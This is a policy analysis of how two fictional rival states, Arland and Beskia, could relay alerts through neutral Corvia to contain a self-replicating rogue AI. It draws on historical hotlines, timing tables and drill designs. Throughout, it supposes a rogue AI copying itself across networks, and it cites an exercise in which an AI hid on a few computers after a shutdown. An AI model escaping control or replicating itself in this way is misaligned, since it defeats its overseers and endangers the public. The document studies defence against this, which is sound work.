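A post staffed around the clock must cover 168 hours a week. When the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint missile-warning centre in Moscow, the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gave each country six crews of two. Each crew would have averaged 28 hours a week on shift, which allowed time for training, leave and handovers. The staffing figures below use the same ratio of six people for every seat.

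| | The neutral's own engineers | Specialists from both sides in one building | Remote duty officers on a shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for round-the-clock cover | 12, for two on duty | 12 from each side, plus 6 interpreters from the neutral | 6 in each capital, if other night staff are already there |
| Equipment | Offline computer for checking files and signatures; secure links to both capitals | The same computer, with a private room and a separate link home for each team | Text and voice line, and an offline computer at each end |
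| Independence from networks the AI may control | Good, unless the AI has reached the neutral too | Best for conversation, which needs no network; the links home are still exposed | Weakest, because both ends are in infected countries |
| What staff may disclose | The alert, and whatever else the sender has released | Items on an agreed list, without their sources | The same items, with every call logged |

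Corvia's own engineers would stay at their posts whatever the two enemies did. But they would know little about the infected networks, so they would still have to send many questions to Arland. Both governments would also have to trust Corvia with details of their weaknesses, and the Crypto AG affair shows why they might hesitate.

Two teams in one building can settle most questions in person, where an AI cannot imitate anyone's voice. Remote officers cost less and work beside the analysts who found the copies, but they need a way to prove who they are and a dedicated cable or radio link that works when the internet doesn't. Any of these teams would also need telephone numbers at the companies that build the models. Godek and Elmgren propose a US-China dialogue that would include industry representatives.

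The 2000 memorandum is a good model for rules on disclosure. It listed what each side would report about a missile launch, set a fixed format for the reports, and let both sides keep their data sources secret. Neither could pass the other's information to a third state without written consent. An AI version would have to let the neutral state's staff see the material, because they could not help without it.

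### One centre that opened and one that never did

In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Moscow later explained that word of the launch had gone to "the wrong department", according to The Independent. As the year 2000 approached, the United States and Russia feared that the date change would cause another false alarm in warning computers, so they decided to put officers from both countries in one room.

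The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability began work at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December 1999. American and Russian officers sat side by side around the clock and watched data from American radars and satellites, an arrangement The Washington Times (1999) described just before the center opened. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reports that each crew had three American officers, three Russians and two American military translators, with a secure telephone line to Moscow.

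For any launch, they were to share only seven facts: the time, place and direction of launch, the time and place of impact, the type of missile, and whether there was one or several. Russia refused to supply electronic data from its sensors. Even this short list had been hard to agree on, and the talks had broken down that spring when NATO bombed Serbia.

The crews detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, although missiles with such a short range were outside the joint mission. FAS calls the centre's operation successful. But the centre was due to run only until mid-January, so its success is better evidence that rival officers can work together in one room than that they could resolve a frightening false alarm.

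The permanent version was the Joint Data Exchange Center, which the two presidents agreed to create in the Moscow memorandum of 4 June 2000. They planned to open it a year later with 16 American and 81 Russian staff, and most of the Russians would be guards and support workers. But the memorandum barred construction until the two sides had agreed who would pay for any damage.

They were still arguing about this eight years later. In a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), American lawyers give the example of a drunken visitor who destroys computer equipment. The Russians provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other, but refused to protect American contractors. The two sides had not settled the question of taxes either. The memorandum's ten-year term ended in 2010, and the centre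 never opened.

Arland and Beskia could avoid most of these disputes by using their embassies in Corvia instead of building anything new. Countries at war usually keep their embassies in neutral capitals, and those embassies already have legal immunity and coded links home. Each country could post its specialists to its embassy, and the two groups could meet in a room at the Corvian foreign ministry where Corvia's engineers work. This combines the first two arrangements, and Corvia's engineers would remain if one side recalled its specialists.

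### The line over Syria

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, when American aircraft were already operating there. That October, the Pentagon announced an air safety agreement that provided for a communication line on the ground. *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) describes the line as a 24-hour link between American officers in Qatar and Russian officers at an air base in Syria. By October 2017, the Americans were speaking to the Russians by phone 15 to 20 times a day, according to The Washington Times (2017).

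A 2017 call shows why specialists are useful. The Russian commander told his American counterpart, General Stephen Townsend, to evacuate a base within 48 hours or face attack. The call came at night and without warning, so a young airman on duty in Qatar had to interpret it. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and the Russian chose to talk.

Townsend then set up a separate team for ground operations under Colonel Robert Hamilton, who describes the work in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). Hamilton had four interpreters, one of whom could wake him at night. With an interpreter in the room, a commander could mute the phone and ask what the other side really meant. Hamilton's job was to explain Russian behaviour to American generals. An earlier American team, which monitored a ceasefire from Geneva, had consisted of military technicians and Middle East experts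 who could not understand why the Russians kept lying to them. A liaison post therefore needs people who know computers and at least one person who knows the enemy.

Talking to the Russians gave the team no power over events. Russian forces fired artillery and missiles just in front of advancing American-backed fighters, and went ahead with most of these strikes even after the Americans had asked them to cancel. In February 2018 the Americans warned the Russian headquarters that they would defend a base in eastern Syria. Russian mercenaries and Syrian forces attacked anyway, and the Americans killed hundreds of them.

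Contacts over the line continued after American missile strikes on a Syrian airfield and the shooting down of a Syrian jet in 2017, according to a Reuters report in The Wire. Weiss and Ng found that Russia had announced several suspensions but that the line had never shut down. The two countries were not at war with each other, though, and each had its own pilots to protect.

Congress had prohibited military cooperation with Russia, so the American officers told the Russians just enough to keep them out of the way. Lawmakers later clarified that the ban did not cover talks to reduce the risk of conflict. Arland should check before a crisis what its own laws allow its liaison to discuss. Otherwise, when Beskia asks a question, the liaison may have to consult a lawyer first.

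### Emergency teams after the invasion of Ukraine

Most countries have a national computer emergency team, which coordinates the response to cyberattacks and deals with its foreign counterparts. In 2013 the United States and Russia arranged for theirs to exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. Such exchanges are harder to maintain than to announce. CISSM's *International Government Cybersecurity Information Sharing Agreements* (2017) counted 196 agreements among 116 countries, but could not establish how much information the countries actually share.

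A later American-Russian group did produce results. In June 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin set up a group of experts on ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Russia arrested several suspects on 14 January 2022. An official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that one of them was responsible for an attack on a major American fuel pipeline.

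Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and much of this cooperation ended:

- On 28 February TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, suspended Russia's RU-CERT.
- In March the Russian security company Kaspersky (2022) protested that its suspension from the wider forum FIRST undermined trust among experts.
- The White House also left the joint working group in March, according to a Russian official in Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). In late 2025 he was still describing its revival as a possibility.

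Some contact may have survived. Digital Watch's *US diplomat* reports that Nathaniel Fick, then the American cyber ambassador, said a channel was still open but gave no details.

According to TIME, the American and Russian militaries instead opened a new line on 1 March, five days after the invasion, to prevent accidental clashes. This was probably because the new line, like the launch notices Russia kept sending, protected each side's own forces, whereas sharing malware data looked like a favour. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies for an AI channel, but in 2022 the military contact held up better. An AI post should therefore have a place for a military officer, and both governments should describe it as protection for their own networks.

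Language barriers, staff turnover and different ways of classifying incidents also hamper emergency teams, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), which draws on interviews with teams from a dozen countries, including Russia. It also reports that some teams have no contact with their own foreign ministry. Some may answer a request only when the problem is spreading to their own country. A self-replicating AI would meet that condition, but someone would still have to be on duty to answer. RU-CERT's entry in the European network's directory gives its business hours as 10:00 to 19:00 on weekdays, which is 45 of the week's 168 hours.

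### Spies, recalls and years without an alert

A specialist who talks to the enemy's specialists may end up in prison at home. In December 2016 Russian authorities arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, a Kaspersky investigator who had long helped Western colleagues pursue criminal hackers. A Western researcher recalled that Stoyanov had always warned against touching anything that involved the state's interests. Reuters' *How 1 Arrest Silenced Russian Contacts for Western Cyber Crime Fighters* (2017) found that contacts soon dried up, partly because Westerners feared endangering the Russians. In 2019 a Moscow court convicted Stoyanov and a former security officer of treason and sentenced them to 14 and 22 years respectively (Rodionov, 2019). In 2023 another court sentenced the founder of a Russian security firm to 14 years, according to Krebs on Security.

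A written mandate listing what liaisons may say would protect a Beskian liaison better than diplomatic immunity in Corvia, which would not help if the liaison's own government brought the charges. Liaisons should also work in pairs and log every conversation, so that each has a witness. None of this would stop a government determined to find traitors, and a frightened liaison may say too little to be useful. Suspicion of liaisons can also be reasonable, because intelligence services would be tempted to recruit the other side's liaisons or put their own officers in the post.

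Governments may also recall their specialists when war begins. Posting them to embassies in a neutral country makes this less likely, since nobody has to live in the enemy's capital. But in 2022, technical contacts broke quickly even between countries that were not fighting each other. The agreement should let either side replace its liaisons with remote duty officers on the same day, using equipment that is already installed and tested. Corvia's engineers would then do the face-to-face work.

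Staff who wait years for an alert will lose their skills, and good engineers will not want the job. The American-Russian line for the Ukraine war shows how quiet such a post could be. Officers tested it twice a day in Russian but used it for only one real message in its first nine months, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*. If the tests ran throughout, the officers made more than 500 test calls. Such calls keep the equipment working and the staff's language skills fresh, but they don't teach anyone to recognise a rogue AI.

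In peacetime the liaisons could exchange ordinary malware reports, as the 2013 agreement intended. In wartime Arland would be reluctant to tell Beskia about flaws that its own hackers were using. Criminal attacks on hospitals would be safer to discuss, since neither government should want them to succeed. The liaisons could also practise on a harmless model with altered weights, to test whether they still ask the right questions. Two-year postings that overlap by a few weeks would let each new liaison meet the other side's staff before the old one left.

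## Timing and testing the whole sequence

Suppose that a rogue AI starts its first copy in Arland at 16:00 on a Monday, and that an analyst sees the first sign of it at 03:10 on Tuesday, the time given on Arland's sample alert. What happens next depends on how well the two governments have prepared, so this section covers three runs of the same outbreak. In the unprepared and improvised runs, the governments have agreed on nothing, but in the improvised run Arland has announced that it will cut its international links at midnight, which gives both governments the same deadline. In the prepared run, they have a standing procedure, delegated authority and technical liaisons.

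The table shows when each step ends and, in brackets, the number of copies by then, for p = 0.33 and 54 minutes per hop.

| Step | Unprepared | Improvised | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Tue 03:10 (34) | Tue 03:10 (34) | Tue 03:10 (34) |
| Detect | Wed 03:10 (69,000) | Tue 05:10 (65) | Tue 04:10 (47) |
| Decide to tell the enemy | Wed 15:10 | Tue 06:10 (89) | Tue 04:20 (50) |
| Draft | Wed 21:10 | Tue 06:50 (110) | Tue 04:40 (55) |
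| Relay | Thu 09:10 | Tue 07:00 (116) | Tue 04:50 (58) |
| Authenticate | Fri 09:10 | Tue 09:00 (220) | Tue 05:30 (72) |
| Decide | Next Tue 09:10 | Tue 22:00 (13,000) | Tue 06:00 (84) |
| Act | Next Tue 21:10 | Tue 23:00 (18,000) | Tue 07:00 (116) |

Only two of these intervals are based on real events. In the unprepared run, Beskia decides five and a half days after Arland hands over the message, about as long as Iran's replies took in the slowest weeks of 2026. In the improvised run, Beskia decides 15 hours after receiving the message, which is the lower estimate for Iran in the April ceasefire. The other times are assumptions, and those for the prepared run are what the procedures would require if everyone followed them.

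The thousandth copy starts at about 13:50 on Tuesday. In the unprepared run, Arland's analysts are still investigating then, so a faster relay could not have helped. The count reaches 69,000 by the time they finish. That is probably more than the number of suitable machines the AI could reach, so the table gives no later counts.

In the improvised run, the head of Beskia's cyber agency has the message at 07:00, almost seven hours before the thousandth copy. Beskia then spends 15 hours checking it and deciding what to do. In the prepared run, Beskian operators have already disconnected the first data centres by 07:00. To shrink the outbreak, the two countries then have to shut down about 29 machines in the first 54 minutes of the prepared run, and about 4,600 in the improvised one.

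Delegated authority accounts for most of the difference. If Beskia had delegated authority in the improvised run and its official decided in half an hour, operators would disconnect the first machines at 10:30, with about 350 copies running. With a standing procedure and no delegation, the alert would reach Beskia at 04:50, but its leaders would still need 15 hours to decide, and about 9,300 copies would be running when operators acted. However, delegation depends partly on the standing procedure, because an official would have little to act on without a signed alert.

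### What a delay costs

The growth formula converts any delay into copies. Each figure below is the factor by which the number of copies grows during the delay.

| Delay | Growth at p = 0.33 | Growth at p = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 hours | 6.7 | 52 |
| 12 hours | 45 | 2,700 |
| 24 hours | 2,000 | 7.4 million |

The AI would run out of suitable machines long before it made 7.4 million copies. Still, a government that loses a day at p = 0.81 has lost the chance to contain the outbreak, unless the stock of machines is small.

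### Which assumptions matter most

The prepared run ends 6.8 hours before the thousandth copy. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else the same.

| Change to the prepared run | Copies when operators act | Time left before 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 6.8 hours |
| First sign comes 6 hours later | 780 | 0.8 hours |
| First sign comes 12 hours later | 5,200 | 5.2 hours too late |
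| 10 copies at the start instead of 1 | 1,160 | Half an hour too late |
| p = 0.06 | 3 | 3.8 days |
| p = 0.5 | 860 | 20 minutes |
| p = 0.81 | 20,000 | 4.5 hours too late |

The success rate matters most. Raising it from 33% to 81% shortens S by more than 11 hours, whereas the prepared sequence lasts only 3 hours 50 minutes from the first sign to the first disconnection. Palisade's measurements leave a plausible range of 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B, which puts S between 16 and 31 hours. The prepared run, at 15 hours from the first copy, is in time across that range, but the improvised run takes 31 hours and is in time only at the lowest rate, 22%.

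Governments can't choose p, but they can look for the AI sooner, and each hour they save in detecting it gives them an extra hour. A tenfold head start for the AI reduces their time by about as much as detecting it seven hours late.

The 03:10 sighting is lucky, because the earlier estimate from Mandiant's dwell times gives only about a one-in-five chance that anyone would notice the outbreak before it passed 34 copies. The chance of someone having noticed reaches even at 107 copies. A prepared response starting then would take effect with about 360 copies running, still three hours before the thousandth. General improvements in network security help only a little. Using the older median detection time of 10 days cited by Air and colleagues, instead of 14, would bring the even-chance sighting forward by only an hour.

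At p = 0.81, the chance that somebody has noticed the outbreak reaches 50% at 222 copies, and the prepared response takes effect at about 2,800. To act in time, the two governments would have to complete the disconnection within about two and a quarter hours of the first sign. Arland could save an hour by sending a provisional alert before its analysts had confirmed the trigger, but Beskia would also have to answer and act faster than anyone has shown to be possible. The prepared channel is therefore too late for a fast outbreak unless somebody notices it by about the 80th copy. At p = 0.33, somebody would have to notice it by about the 300th.

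The improvised run can succeed if Arland shuts down enough of the copies on its own territory. Suppose half the copies are in each country at 05:10 on Tuesday, and from then on Arland shuts down every copy on its territory as soon as it appears. By 23:00, when Beskia acts, there would be about 670 copies instead of 18,000. Perfect enforcement is unrealistic, but the calculation is a good argument against waiting for the enemy's answer before starting the clean-up.

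The unprepared run is fast enough only if the outbreak is very slow or runs out of machines before reaching the containment threshold. Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to double every three days. At that rate, if somebody noticed at the even-chance point, about 25 copies would be running when Beskia acted two weeks after the first copy, though the threshold might also be low for such devices. Even if the AI needed ten hours to find each new server, it would spread slightly too fast. Under the same assumptions, Beskia would act nine hours after the thousandth copy, when there would be about 1,300.

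### What tabletop exercises found about speed

Deciding takes longer than any other step in both slow runs, so it would be useful to know how quickly a government could decide about a rogue AI. Tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials in an invented crisis, have not shown this because the published accounts do not record how long individual decisions took.

Smith and colleagues describe the most relevant exercise, a RAND exercise on rogue AI agents. Each run lasted two hours. The players first discussed a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They then learned that a week had passed and that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. That week came from the script, so it is not evidence of how long an investigation would take.

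The players' arguments do show what would slow a real committee down. They wanted to prepare for war if China was behind the attack, and to work with China on locking down networks if a rogue AI was. They could not easily do both, so they put great weight on attribution. They thought isolating suspect data centres need not wait for attribution. In every run they considered international cooperation vital, including with China, but expected the channels for it to be hard to set up in time. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that already existed.

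In April 2025, Washington officials and researchers heard similar complaints at a smaller exercise on a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of such events. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every scenario. His doubt is a fair objection to a general plan, but a weaker one to a procedure for a single kind of alert.

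A different RAND scenario concerned a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Pre-delegation does something similar, with the leaders' consent.

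In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a player recalls an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress. The players shut the AI down internationally by unplugging all the servers, but they needed a few months of game time to do it properly. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players lost. This is one person's memory of one game, and the time the shutdown took depended on the game's rules.

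RAND could collect real timings with fairly little extra work. Girven, writing about the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each run already has a notetaker, so the organisers would only need to record when players received each piece of information and when they agreed on an order. Displaying a running count of the AI's copies would also let players see how far it had spread during their discussion.

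### Routine test messages

A drill with the real channel is better evidence than a game, and the simplest drill is a test message that asks for a reply. The American and Russian operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline test it every hour, according to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*. The UN's disarmament office tests its cyber directory every six months by emailing all the listed contacts and asking them to reply within 48 hours. (Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, gives the time limit as 24 hours.)

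Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a record of a UN meeting, gives the results of the test on 10 December 2024. Of 281 contacts, 179 replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 never replied. The office did not account for the other 13. In 20 of the 112 participating states, nobody replied. If two states picked at random needed to reach each other, the chance that both had at least one contact who replied would be about two thirds. A contact who met the 48-hour deadline could still have replied a day after an outbreak passed 1,000 copies.

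The office asked states to save its address so that its messages would not end up in junk mail. It also noted that the December test fell close to Christmas. Both findings are useful because a real warning about an AI could also be filtered as junk or arrive during a holiday. Other directories may have worse problems that no one has noticed. Dominioni (2023), in *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, reviewed ten directories and found that their managers often had no data on whether members used them.

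How often to test depends on how long a fault can safely go unnoticed. If a contact's details go out of date once a year on average, and staff correct them at the next test, testing every six months leaves them wrong about a fifth of the time. Testing twice a day, as American and Russian officers did on their line for the Ukraine war, would reduce that to less than 0.1 per cent. Arland and Beskia should therefore exchange a short test through Corvia twice a day.

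They should send a complete alert form, marked as an exercise, once a week. The first hotline test, in August 1963, was a sentence that used every letter and number key on the teletype, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains. The weekly form should likewise use every field, including the fingerprint, the code and the signature. The reply should answer a simple question about the text, because an automatic acknowledgement doesn't show that a person has read it.

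States resisted tests of the UN directory at first, partly out of concern for their sovereignty. Dominioni's 2026 account suggests that states accepted the tests more readily once they were part of running the directory instead of a separate measure. Arland and Beskia could likewise include the test schedule in the original agreement.

Passing such tests is only a first step. The Independent's *Hello?* reports that when the United States opened its line to the Russian military in 2022, a Pentagon spokesman cited a test call the Russians had picked up as evidence that it worked. At a UN meeting in July 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina's delegate argued that the directory's success also depends on states having enough confidence to use it when they need it. Vanuatu's delegate said this confidence comes from "the certainty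 of what happens when one is used". Testing what happens after contact is made requires officials to go through the later steps as well.

### Three harder drills

The UN's first simulation for its directory, in March 2025, used three-hour online sessions scheduled to suit each region's time zones. That is sensible for training, but it does not show who answers at 3 am on a Sunday. For a night drill, Corvia would choose a time at random and, without notice, send each side an alert marked as an exercise. Officials would go through the whole sequence until a technician was standing at the equipment, ready to disconnect it. Once or twice a year, they would also isolate a data centre set aside for the purpose. Both sides' armed forces should know that a drill may come that month, so that neither mistakes it for preparation for an attack.

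To test what happens when the leader is out of reach, the organisers take away the telephones of the minister and the usual deputy, and send them any messages by courier. The official should take the delegated actions without asking, but should not cut network links until the named deputy approves. Halfway through, the organisers should have the minister cancel the delegated authority, to find out how long the cancellation takes to arrive and whether the official can tell a genuine one from a forgery.

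**Without the internet.** In one run of RAND's exercise, players pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. In this drill, staff therefore use only a dedicated line, radio or paper, not email, messaging apps or ordinary telephones. Someone may have to read the 64-character fingerprint aloud. If the listener mishears one character in a hundred, there is a 47% chance of at least one mistake, so the listener should read it back in groups of four. Corvia's embassy may also discover that it never obtained Beskia's consent for a radio transmitter.

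### What to record

Corvia should log the time at every handover, using one clock. The prepared run supplies the targets.

| Interval | Target | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to handing over the alert | 90 minutes | Analysts wait for certainty, or ministers reopen the argument about telling the enemy |
| Handover to receipt by the cyber agency | 10 minutes | The alert sits at the foreign ministry or in a junk-mail folder |
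| Follow-up questions | 40 minutes | The liaisons have to refer every question home |
| Choosing an action | 30 minutes | The official telephones a minister for permission to use authority already granted |
| Order to disconnection | 60 minutes | Operators dispute the order, or isolate the wrong site |

The log should also include errors in the text, unanswered tests, and the time operators need to reconnect a site after a false alarm. If replies are quick in announced tests and slow in unannounced ones, staff have been preparing for the tests.

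Average times are misleading because copies multiply. Suppose nine relays take 10 minutes each and a tenth takes 12 hours. The average delay is 1 hour 21 minutes, during which the number of copies would grow about 1.5-fold at p = 0.33. But the average of the growth during each relay is 5.4-fold, almost all of it from the slow one. Corvia should therefore report the slowest times as well as the average, and investigate each slow relay.

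Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95% would take almost five years of monthly drills without a failure.

The full log would help an attacker because it shows the hours when each country responds slowly. Corvia should give each government its own response times but only the other's pass or fail results. If Beskia failed three night drills in a row, Arland would need to know so it could be ready to issue a public warning sooner.
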